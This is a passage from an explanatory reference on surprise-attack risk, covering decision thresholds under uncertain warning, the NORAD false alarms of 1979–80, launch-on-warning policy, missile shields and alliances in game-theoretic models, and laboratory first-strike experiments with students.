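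An easy step that protects very little would not have this effect. If the partial response still left the agent losing 90 to a hostile opponent, the threshold would be 0.167 for the partial response and 0.407 for the full one, the latter hardly higher than before. For example, putting guards on alert at an airfield takes little effort and is easy to undo, but it doesn't protect the bombers from a missile, so it shouldn't make a commander more patient.

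The table also understates the value of the partial response because it treats the decision as final, when the agent can keep watching after taking that step. If it learned the truth in time to respond in full, for a total loss of 22, its average loss at even odds would fall from 16 to 12.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two decades later, computer faults tested a longer series of graded steps. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected data from satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and from radars that tracked missiles in flight. When the data looked suspicious, duty officers at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and a backup command centre held a conference. In *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted how often the officers reached each step between January 1979 and June 1980.

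| Conference | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Explain readings that posed no threat | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Judge a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Bring in senior officers and take first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Bring in the president | 0 |

A falling rocket body caused one of the four threat assessments, and a Soviet training launch from submarines caused another. Faults inside the warning system caused the other two. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into the live displays. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

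At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. Within two minutes SAC had sent its crews to their bombers to start the engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. No satellite or radar had detected a launch. The numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern, and screens at different command posts showed different attacks, so the officers soon concluded that the data were false. The bombers never left their parking places, and SAC ended the alert after 33 minutes.

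Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The error returned, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

Brown wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), another memo to Carter, that "nothing irreversible was done". The record supports this. SAC acted on very weak evidence, as an agent should in the three-action example, and nobody came close to ordering an attack.

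The steps were not entirely under control, though. On 3 June the duty officer at the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference automatically triggered other precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff, and it left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, which was a bad sign even if the flight itself was harmless.

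The military then demanded better evidence for even the mildest steps. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of an attack. Under the new rules, he would usually first compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. In the same month, the Joint Chiefs told commanders not to move forces on computer-generated data unless the sensors confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history released by the National Security Archive. A low threshold for caution is useful when better evidence will arrive too late, but the stricter rules were sensible here because the sensor data was already on another screen and took very little time to check.

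Repeated false alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. Brown worried that officers who had seen several would ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it, since there was some confusion even after the officers knew the June data were wrong.

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the computer errors, or if the two governments had been in a serious confrontation. None of the incidents happened during a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, so they are weak evidence about how the system would have performed when officers already expected an attack.

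### How the precautions looked from Moscow

A bomber that will turn back looks the same on radar as one that will attack. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the UN Security Council about American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons "in the direction of the frontiers of the Soviet Union" (title of the complaint in the Council's *Security Council Official Records*, 1958). The United States proposed an Arctic inspection zone to guard against surprise attack, but the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution, according to the catalogue entry for the Council's *Draft resolution* (1958).

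The complaint rested partly on a mistaken press report that SAC often sent its bombers toward the Soviet Union when unexplained shapes appeared on radar. American officials replied that such flights had taken place only in planned exercises. Time wrote that SAC constantly took off on real and test alerts, but that none of its bombers had reached a turning point because of a false radar signal.

Wohlstetter nevertheless warned against dismissing the Soviet charges as propaganda. He also doubted that the inspection flights Eisenhower had proposed could settle the matter. A camera at 40,000 feet could photograph a bomber, but it couldn't show whether the crew was training, waiting for orders or on its way to attack.

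In March 1958, after a Soviet protest about an American aircraft, Eisenhower recalled that his military advisers had urged him to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving toward the United States. He said the Soviets might think the same way and mistake an American overflight for the start of a nuclear war, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. That same month, the Air Force told SAC to launch its bombers on doubtful warnings.

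The United States had also made its bomber launches harder to interpret by using some of them as threats. According to Time, it put alert crews in the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would appear on Soviet radar. If a government sometimes launches bombers to intimidate its opponent, the opponent has less reason to believe that the next launch is only a precaution.

European mobilisation in 1914 had the same defect in a worse form. According to a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, countries took the same steps to prepare for a war as to launch one, and stopping was dangerous once the railways had begun to move armies to the border. Positive control was better designed, because the bombers went home unless they were ordered to continue. The United States could therefore reverse the step easily, but the design did not make it easy for the Soviet Union to tell that the step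 was only a precaution.

The threshold calculation should include the risk of being misread. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a harmless opponent mistakes the partial response for an attack, and the resulting war brings a loss of 100. The average loss from taking the step against a harmless opponent rises from 2 to 11.8, and the threshold for taking it rises from 0.028 to 0.144. Fairly weak evidence still justifies the step, but not every radar blip does. A harmless opponent may also become hostile in reaction to the step, which the calculation captures only roughly.

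After the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet warning systems might detect an American alert and lead Soviet officers to start their own, which American officers would then see. An official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. Starting bombers' engines on the ground is less likely to set off such an exchange than sending the bombers north, because it is less visible and brings no weapon closer to its target.

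### Accidents on airborne alert

For much of the 1960s, SAC kept some armed bombers in the air all the time so that it would not have to depend on warning. But constant flying with nuclear weapons led to crashes. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker above Palomares in Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell from the wreckage. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. In January 1968 another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, where the conventional explosives in all four bombs went off. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

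The Thule bomber was there to monitor the base's missile warning radar, so that its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack or a technical fault. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have destroyed the radar and looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Schelling had argued that airborne alert might cause more accidents while reducing the pressure to decide for war. The crash does not refute his argument, but it shows that the two risks are connected, because an accident to a protective force can create the false alarm that the force was supposed to make harmless.

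SAC stopped its routine flights with nuclear weapons after the crash at Thule. Brown explained in 1980 that, with the bombers on the ground, SAC had to raise their readiness whenever it received a missile warning, however unlikely the warning seemed. The engine starts of June 1980 were therefore one drawback of a policy that avoided more such crashes.

### Why planners kept the option to fire on warning

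A ballistic missile has no crew to turn it around. Wohlstetter noted that any device for recalling or deflecting one in flight might fail, so a government would need much clearer evidence before firing. The Air Force accepted this in 1958 and used it as an argument for launching the bombers instead. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should ever fire "irrecallable" missiles solely because a warning system had indicated an attack.

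The Minuteman missile, which entered service in 1962, burned solid fuel and could leave its silo within seconds of an order. In the early 1970s, satellites extended the warning of an attack by Soviet land-based missiles to between 25 and 30 minutes. A president could therefore order a launch on warning, which means firing after the sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The Joint Chiefs defined "launch under attack" in the same way, although others use the term for a launch that waits for stronger confirmation. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives.

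By then the United States had missile submarines that the Soviet Union could not reliably find, so it could retaliate without firing early. Planners kept the option of firing early for other reasons, which the National Security Archive (2019) has traced through declassified documents.

Minuteman missiles sat in fixed silos, and the Soviet Union was building missiles that could each carry several accurate warheads. Some American officials feared that these could destroy most of the Minuteman force. Harold Brown, then a member of the team negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, argued in 1970 that the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make such an attack "relatively risky and unattractive", because the warheads might land on empty silos. The possibility of such a launch could deter an attack even if no president would have ordered one. Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national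 security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the United States seeming irrational to Soviet leaders on this subject.

The second worry was that a president who waited might still have American submarines but no way to send them orders. Hart and Goldwater reported that missiles from Soviet submarines could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts soon after the first warning.

The command system's vulnerability was a reason to fire early, but it also made firing early difficult. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1981 that in one scenario the system would come under attack only three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The remedy was to protect the command system better, and the Reagan administration spent heavily on doing so.

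Some planners also wanted to limit the damage to the United States by destroying Soviet weapons before they could be used. In the 1960s the Air Force assigned Minuteman missiles to about 600 "time-urgent" targets, including bomber bases and missile sites. Since some missiles would fail, it expected to need an average of 1.67 per target. Speed matters a great deal for this purpose, and a retaliatory force does not provide it by surviving for weeks under the sea. But an enemy that had just fired most of its missiles would have few left in its silos to destroy.

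Under the threshold formula, the threshold for firing depends heavily on this last point. Suppose that firing on a false alarm causes 100 units of harm, because it starts a nuclear war, and that riding out a real attack also results in 100. If firing before impact would save only some missiles, reducing the harm by 2, the threshold is 100/102, or 98 percent. If it would also prevent enough other damage to reduce the harm by 30 in total, the threshold falls to 100/130, or 77 percent.

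A warning system can fall far short of either figure. Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on President Nixon's staff, reported that half of the initial warnings from one type of radar were false and the new satellite might give one false alarm a year. If a surprise attack came once in a thousand years on average, an alarm from that satellite alone would have about a 0.1 percent chance of being real.

If officials in a crisis thought there was a 10 percent chance of an attack within the week, and the satellite still gave one false alarm a year, an alarm that week would have about an 84 percent chance of being real. Officials who expected to save 30 would now fire, and those who expected to save only missiles would wait. But the 10 percent is a guess by frightened people, so officials are most likely to believe a false alarm when they are least able to judge it calmly.

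### The critics inside the government

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reportedly lost his temper when a general justified a new warning satellite as a way to launch on warning. He said the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived.

Paul Nitze, one of the most hawkish officials of the period, said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. He conceded that the United States might be forced into it if its silos became vulnerable, and listed moving the missiles to sea as one way to avoid that choice. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the arms talks, asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire missiles in response to signals that might be wrong. The top officer in the Soviet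 delegation later suggested that American military manuals already assumed they would.

In 1975, RAND analysts wanted the United States to have the technical ability to launch during an attack, so that no enemy could count on destroying the missiles in their silos, but they opposed announcing it as a policy. They did not think land-based missiles were important enough for their survival to depend on such a decision. Officials in Carter's Defense Department wrote that the president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that as a matter of policy he should not have to.

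On 1 October 1979 a launch-under-attack option using only Minuteman missiles entered the American war plan. William Odom, a military officer on Carter's national security staff, wanted it removed because the warning system was "just not good enough" to tell whether the missiles were under attack. He also found the targets hard to defend. The missiles would hit empty Soviet silos and some conventional forces, perhaps provoking a larger Soviet response, and their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike. Less than six weeks after the option took effect, NORAD's test software produced a false warning of a Soviet attack.

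Supporters could answer that the warning system had several independent sensors. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, had called the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds of sensor "infinitesimal". The incidents of 1979 and 1980 partly support them, since the sensors never reported an attack and officers used that fact to reject the false data. But the faults arose in the computers that combined and passed on the sensors' reports, and the analysts had left those computers out of their calculation. Independent sensors are useful only if the people deciding can see what each one has detected.

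### American, Russian and Chinese practice

American policy has kept the option of launching missiles on warning while trying not to depend on it. President Reagan directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners unsure how it would respond. His directive set a lower threshold for "recallable" bombers than for missiles, requiring the country to be ready to launch the bombers once it had warning that a nuclear attack had begun.

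As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush criticised the quick-launch posture, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither took the missiles off high alert. Congress had made that harder in 1996 by barring the executive branch from lowering the missile force's alert status on its own. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces were meant to withstand a first strike. About 400 Minuteman missiles remained in silos, ready to launch within minutes.

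Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the posture, argued that it became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that the Soviet Union never adopted it. The National Security Archive read Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia would strike back on warning. Under the nuclear doctrine it published in November 2024, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies. The doctrine permits a launch before impact but does not require one.

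For decades, China kept a small nuclear force that it expected to use only after absorbing an attack. It has since built more than 300 silos in three new fields, along with satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably put missiles in more than 100 of the silos and was making progress toward an "early warning counterstrike", its military's term for launching on warning. China also has mobile launchers and missile submarines. If its leaders doubt that these could escape American surveillance, they have a stronger reason to fire early than American leaders have had since they gained missile submarines, which let them wait.

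## Missile shields and defensive alliances

A country that fears a surprise attack can also try to shoot down incoming missiles. If a shield worked, waiting for better evidence would be less dangerous. When President George W. Bush began deploying a missile shield in 2002, abandoning a 1972 treaty that restricted such systems, his government maintained that the shield would only reduce the harm from an incoming strike and so threatened nobody.

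Russia and China disagreed. They jointly condemned that shield in 2008 and, in May 2025, the Golden Dome, a far more ambitious American plan that includes weapons in orbit. In a statement that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, they complained that the plan ignored the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms. They also accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first, as Liang reported in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (2025). A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

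In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) compared a shield with an ally's promise of help, using a model in which both arguments have some force.

### Peace without fear

In the model, two identical countries choose each year whether to stay peaceful or attack, without seeing each other's choice. Once either attacks, both fight in every later year. A discount factor measures how much they care about the future. At 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 80 percent of the same benefit now, and one in two years counts for 64 percent. Adding up all the years gives four values, shown here with invented numbers.

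| | Situation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π | Permanent peace | 2 every year: 2 / (1 − 0.8) | 10 |
| F | Striking first at a peaceful rival | 4.6 at once, then war: 4.6 + 0.8 × 3 | 7 |
| W | War that both start at the same moment | 0.6 every year: 0.6 / (1 − 0.8) | 3 |
| S | Suffering a surprise attack | −4.4 at once, then war: −4.4 + 0.8 × 3 | −2 |

Suppose both countries know exactly what peace is worth. If Π is greater than F, as it is here (10 against 7), neither would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. Each can then count on the other to stay peaceful, so peace can last. It is just as secure whatever the value of S, even −1,000, because neither country expects a surprise attack.

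In this setting, a shield for one country always makes peace harder to keep. Only the long war that follows an attack deters an attacker, and a shield makes that war less painful for its owner. This raises the owner's F, so peace has to be worth more to stop the owner from attacking.

### How slight uncertainty brings in fear

Real governments never have exactly the same information. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore let the value of peace vary from year to year and gave each country its own slightly inaccurate estimate of that value. Very occasionally, peace is worth so little that a country would attack even a rival it trusted. A country with a slightly higher estimate has to worry that its rival's estimate is lower and that the rival will attack. It may then attack too, which worries a country with a still higher estimate. This fear can spread until countries attack even though both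 would much rather have peace.

How far the fear spreads depends on S. Consider a country whose estimate is exactly at the point where it would switch from attacking to staying peaceful. Its rival is identical and switches at the same point, and the rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. The country therefore sees an even chance of an attack. At those odds, staying peaceful gives it the average of Π and S, while attacking gives it the average of F and W. Peace is the better choice only if

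Π − F > W − S

In the example this is 3 against 5, so peace fails. More accurate estimates would not change that outcome, because however small the errors are, a country at the switching point still can't tell which side of the point its rival is on.

For countries with different payoffs, the condition becomes a comparison of two products:

(Π − F₁) × (Π − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁) × (W₂ − S₂)

with both terms on the left positive. Each term has a familiar meaning. Π − F is what a country throws away by attacking a peaceful rival, so it is the cost of a false alarm, a. It is also the predatory incentive with its sign reversed. W − S is the preemptive incentive, or the cost of a missed threat, m. Each country's threshold for attacking is a / (a + m), as before, and a little algebra turns the product condition into a simpler one: the two countries' thresholds must add up to more than 100 percent. A nervous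 country can therefore live in peace with a sufficiently calm one. In the example both thresholds are 3/8, or 37.5 percent, which is too low.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found a similar weakness in a model where countries are unsure whether military technology favours attackers or defenders. If it favours attackers, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma; if it favours defenders, they are in a Stag Hunt, where each would cooperate if it trusted the other. Each country gets its own estimate of the balance between attack and defence, accurate to within a small margin.

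Suppose there were a lowest reading at which either country would cooperate. A country with that reading would see at least a 50 percent chance that its rival had a lower reading and would defect. If the country's own threshold for defecting is below 50 percent, it should defect too, which contradicts the assumption. So neither country ever cooperates, even when both are certain that they are in a Stag Hunt and each is certain that the other knows it. Some doubt always remains further along the chain of what each knows about the other's knowledge.

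Talking may not help, since each country wants the other to cooperate even when it plans to defect itself. Acharya and Ramsay proved that messages from only one country make no difference if that country chooses from a finite list. When each country could send one of two messages, the proof covered only thresholds below about 12 percent. They did not settle whether a richer conversation would work. Talk looked more promising in earlier models, but there each country was unsure of the other's private costs.

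This pessimistic result depends on a missed threat being worse than a false alarm. In one of Acharya and Ramsay's examples, the loss is 8 from a false alarm and 4 from a missed threat, which puts the threshold at 67 percent. The countries can then cooperate at any reading comfortably above the dangerous range. Mutual suspicion also remains possible, so a lower m allows cooperation but does not guarantee it.

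### A shield and an ally compared

Suppose country 1 builds a shield that is worth 0.5 to it in each year of an ordinary war and 1 in the year of a surprise attack on it. The shield also reduces its rival's gain from a surprise attack by 1. The benefits to country 1 add up over a long war, so its S rises from −2 to 1 and its W from 3 to 5.5. But its F also rises, from 7 to 9, because the shield would protect it from retaliation if it attacked first.

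Suppose instead that country 1 has no shield but has an ally that will fight for it only if the rival attacks first. From the following year, the ally's help adds 0.75 a year to country 1's payoff and subtracts the same amount from the attacker's. Country 1's S again rises to 1, but its F stays at 7, and the rival's F falls to 4.

| | Country 1: F, W, S | Country 2: F, W, S | Product of Π − F | Product of W − S | Peace? |
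|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7, 3, −2 | 7, 3, −2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 5 = 25 | Fails |
| Shield for country 1 | 9, 5.5, 1 | 6, 3, −2 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 4.5 × 5 = 22.5 | Fails by more |
| Ally for country 1 | 7, 3, 1 | 4, 3, −2 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Holds |

In the last two rows, the shield and the ally leave country 1 equally well off after a surprise attack, but the shield lowers its threshold for attacking from 37.5 to 18 percent, while the ally raises it to 60 percent. The shield barely reduces the preemptive incentive, because it helps almost as much in a war that both sides start together as in a surprise attack. It also removes most of the loss from a false alarm, since country 1 would give up only 1 by attacking a peaceful rival. The resilient agent at the start of this reference became more patient because its protection left its loss from a false alarm unchanged.

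The alliance works better than the shield mainly because the ally's help depends on a condition that an aggressor can't meet. The alliance also hurts the attacker more than the shield does, but peace would still hold, by 12 to 10, if the ally took just 1 from the rival's F, as the shield does.

The ally must therefore be able to tell who struck first. If it can't, and fights on country 1's side after any surprise attack, country 1's F would rise to 10, exactly what peace is worth, and the prospect of war would no longer restrain it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cited NATO as a defensive alliance but thought that disputes over who started a conflict could become a problem as it expanded. They saw the same concern in American policy toward Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which replaced a mutual defence treaty, deliberately left out a promise of collective defence.

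The model also assumes that the ally keeps its promise. If country 1 thought help might not come, its S would rise by less. A shield, by contrast, does not depend on another government's decision during a war.

### When a shield makes peace easier

A shield can help if it protects the victim of a surprise attack much better than it protects a country in an ordinary war. In the example, the shield would have to be worth more than 1.9 in the year of the surprise attack, but it is worth only 1. The shelters that Wohlstetter wanted for American bombers come closer to this, because they matter most to a country whose bombers are still on the ground and much less to one that has already sent its bombers to attack.

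The requirement is harder to meet when countries are patient, because the shield reduces fear only in the first year of a war but protects an aggressor in every later year. With the same yearly payoffs, the shield would need to be worth 0.1 in the year of the attack if the discount factor were 0.5, and 4.9 if it were 0.9. Chassang and Padró i Miquel concluded that one-sided shields are probably destabilising when countries care about the distant future.

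That conclusion depends heavily on the war lasting forever, which is a strange assumption about nuclear war. If the war in the example ended after the surprise attack and one more year of fighting, with nothing for either side afterwards, the same shield would help slightly, lowering the value of peace needed to prevent an attack from 10.1 to 9.6. The shield would still protect an aggressor, which counts against it, but that protection would no longer add up over endless years.

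Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, also doubted that two countries could keep fighting after a large nuclear exchange. In their version, an attack leads to one severe round of punishment, after which the countries return to peace. They found that equal shields do not affect whether peace can last, while unequal shields endanger it. If each country cares as much about the damage it inflicts as about the damage it suffers, both need a discount factor of at least 0.25 to keep the peace without shields. Giving one country a shield that stops 20 percent of an attack raises its minimum to 0.39 and lowers its rival's to 0.16, so the shielded country is harder to deter.

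The finding about equal shields is limited by two assumptions. Giacomello and Lambertini assumed that shields shrink the gains and losses from war in the same proportion, so the balance between temptation and punishment stays the same. They also assumed that both countries know all the payoffs, which leaves out fear. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, giving both countries the shield from the example would raise the value of peace they need from 12 to 12.5. A treaty that allowed both sides the same defences would therefore not necessarily make those defences harmless.

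Neither model includes the new weapons a rival might build in response. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that this response could leave the United States worse off even if the Golden Dome never works. Russia and China have to plan for what it might eventually do, and a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars gives them reason to assume the worst. The treaty limits on American and Russian warheads lapsed in February 2026, so Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian delivery systems as a response to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty.

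Putin had an obvious reason to blame Washington for weapons he may have wanted anyway, so the speech is weak evidence about how much of the build-up the shield caused. But Lamb and Grego also think nobody can build an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. If they are right, the Golden Dome would make rivals more dangerous without making a missed threat much less harmful. They especially worry about interceptors meant to hit missiles just after launch, which would have to act so quickly that crises would become more automated and error-prone. That would undo much of the benefit of having time to wait.

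### Guns and nuclear weapons

Fear also complicates the usual argument for deterrence, that more destructive weapons make war less attractive. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), Chassang and Padró i Miquel examined what happens when both sides acquire more weapons. Without fear, more weapons always make peace easier, because they lower F. With fear, the value of peace has to exceed F + W − S, and more weapons can raise that total by making a surprise attack much worse for its victim. An example with invented numbers, in which peace is worth 10, shows how this can happen.

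| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Value of peace needed | Peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few and simple | 7 | 3 | −2 | 12 | Fails |
| Automatic guns | 6 | 1 | −8 | 15 | Fails by more |
| Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike | −90 | −95 | −100 | −85 | Holds |
| Nuclear weapons that a first strike can destroy | −10 | −60 | −100 | 30 | Fails by most |

Guns make striking first slightly less attractive and being struck far worse, so the preemptive incentive grows from 5 to 9. Once both sides have enough nuclear weapons, both lose almost everything no matter who starts, so attacking early gains little. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggested this might explain why nuclear weapons seemed to deter war between the superpowers while the spread of semi-automatic weapons seemed to fuel civil wars in Africa. They did not test this explanation against data, and those conflicts differ in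 many other ways.

The last row shows the importance of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's assumption that the preemptive incentive is smallest when arsenals are very large. Wohlstetter's unprotected bombers are a counterexample, so large arsenals reduce this incentive only if they can survive an attack.

A very unequal balance of power can also reduce fear. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by attacking first because it will lose either way. But the weaker side has to keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive, or the stronger side will attack for gain.

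Peacekeepers who arrive late also offer protection with mixed effects. When neither side fears attack, a promise that outsiders will stop a war after a year or two makes war more likely, because it shortens the attacker's punishment. When the sides do fear attack, the promise may help by limiting what the victim of a surprise attack can lose. It helps most reliably when the first striker's advantage grows during the war, as it might if the attacker captured land that the victim needed in order to recover. If victims can soon hit back effectively, late peacekeepers mainly protect the aggressor, so peacekeepers need to either arrive early or stay out. Unlike the ally in the earlier example, these peacekeepers impose the same settlement on both sides, whoever started the war.

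Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, models states that choose how heavily to arm as well as whether to attack, and finds another case in which an intermediate balance is worse than either extreme. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely, but the wars tend to be short and small. States do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they need heavy armament to keep the peace and fight long, destructive wars when deterrence fails.

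### When a costly war encourages challenges

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a country attacks a rival either to gain from it or to avoid being caught by surprise. Many crises instead begin when a country seizes something and leaves its opponent to decide whether getting it back is worth a war. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models this with two countries that each hold part of a disputed territory. Either can send in troops to claim more. If both do, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight, and the challenger may have a better chance of winning because it moved first.

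Raising the cost of war can make war more likely in this model. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, and a country that responds to a challenge has a 40 percent chance of winning all of it. If war costs the country 0.1, fighting is worth 0.3, so it will accept any settlement worth at least that much. If war costs 0.2, it will settle for 0.2. The challenger can therefore demand more, which gives both countries more reason to challenge, and they may do so at the same time. This effect lasts until war costs 0.4, when fighting is worth nothing and the country will give up the whole territory to avoid it. Beyond that point a challenger has nothing more to gain, so further increases only make both countries more careful.

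The same curve applies when a country becomes more resilient. If war would be catastrophic for both sides, protection that makes it somewhat less catastrophic first encourages challenges, so partial protection could be more dangerous than none. Protection starts to discourage challenges only when it becomes much better, because countries are then less willing to concede.

The effect of a country's defences depends on which game the country and its opponent are playing. In a Stag Hunt, aggression comes from fear, and a country that thinks its opponent will challenge is more inclined to challenge too. In chicken, aggression comes from a lack of fear, and a country that expects a challenge is more inclined to back down. Baliga and Sjöström found that their game is chicken when war does great harm. It becomes a Stag Hunt when war does little harm and moving first is a large advantage, provided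 that countries care more about keeping land than gaining it.

In chicken, a defence system helps a country by making the country look tougher, which persuades its opponent to hold back. In a Stag Hunt, looking tougher can frighten the opponent into a challenge, so a country that would otherwise concede everything may do better with weaker defences. But if the country would already resist large demands, a defence system helps in either game, because the country will concede even less and its opponent will have less to gain from a challenge.

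A very effective missile shield could turn chicken into a Stag Hunt if its main effect were to make war much less damaging. Governments would then need to reassure opponents they had previously needed to deter. If the shield mainly removed the advantage of moving first, it could instead turn a Stag Hunt into chicken, and a reassuring gesture might invite a challenge.

Baliga and Sjöström assumed that a country can always avoid war by conceding. Their results therefore fit Russia's seizure of Crimea or China's island-building in the South China Sea better than they fit a missile attack, which does its damage before the victim can concede. Baliga and Sjöström noted that surprise attacks that lead straight to war could produce a Stag Hunt even when war is extremely damaging.

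## Experiments in which people and language models can strike first

Models of surprise attack predict that fear alone can make two sides fight even when neither has anything to gain by fighting. Nobody can test this on governments, but economists and psychologists have tested it on students, with small sums of money at stake.

The simplest test is the first-strike game, which Abbink and de Haan (2014) introduced in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns far less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker. The attacker makes no money by striking, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never strike.

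Abbink and de Haan ran four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, which led up to 80 percent of subjects to strike. Players were considerably less hostile when they came to trust each other.

### Rockets and certain retaliation

A victim in that game could never hit back. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons that made retaliation possible. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player won between A$1.70 and A$3.40 in a lottery and could spend A$1 on a rocket, which was ready in the next round. In any round, a player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. The instructions avoided military language and called the rockets "tokens".

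A strike ruined the player with fewer rockets, even if that player launched it, and ruined both players if they had equal numbers. A ruined player lost all earlier lottery winnings, kept only 10 percent of later ones and could not strike again.

By the threshold formula, a player who is ahead gains from striking even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose each lottery pays A$2.50. A player ruined halfway through loses the A$15 already won and A$13.50 of the A$15 still to come, or A$28.50 in all. For a player who is ahead, a needless strike costs A$1.50, and a strike that prevents an attack saves A$27. The threshold is therefore 1.50 / 28.50, or about 5 percent. It is even lower for a player who would otherwise keep buying rockets to stay ahead. But when neither player is ahead, striking costs A$30 if the other player is harmless and saves nothing if the other is hostile, so no amount of suspicion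 justifies it.

The students behaved very differently from players who are sure that everyone is rational and cares only about money. Such players would not need rockets. None of them would pay A$1.50 for a useless strike in the last round, so none would need a rocket for that round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: both start with no rockets and see each other's total | 29 | 13 (45%) |
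| Hidden: neither sees the other's total | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| Unequal: one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Unequal with trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

In the baseline version, nobody struck when both players had the same number of rockets. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round, so neither gained a lead, and all 12 pairs stayed at peace. In the other 17 pairs, a player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the lead appeared. Six of the 13 strikes came in the second round, the earliest in which a lead was possible.

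Guaranteed retaliation deterred attacks very well, but it was expensive. Each player in the 12 evenly armed pairs spent A$12 on rockets, about two-fifths of a typical player's lottery winnings, to prevent an attack that would have earned the attacker nothing.

Most of this spending came from fear. In a survey after the baseline and hidden games, 82 percent of those who had bought rockets said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5 percent said they wanted to attack. But fear doesn't explain three of the baseline strikes, which came in the final round, when the victim was behind and could do no more harm.

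### Hidden arsenals, unequal arsenals and trade

When players could not see each other's rockets, strikes almost stopped. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead at some point without knowing it, and neither player struck in any of these pairs. All three strikes in this version ruined both players, and one of the strikers later admitted pressing the button by mistake.

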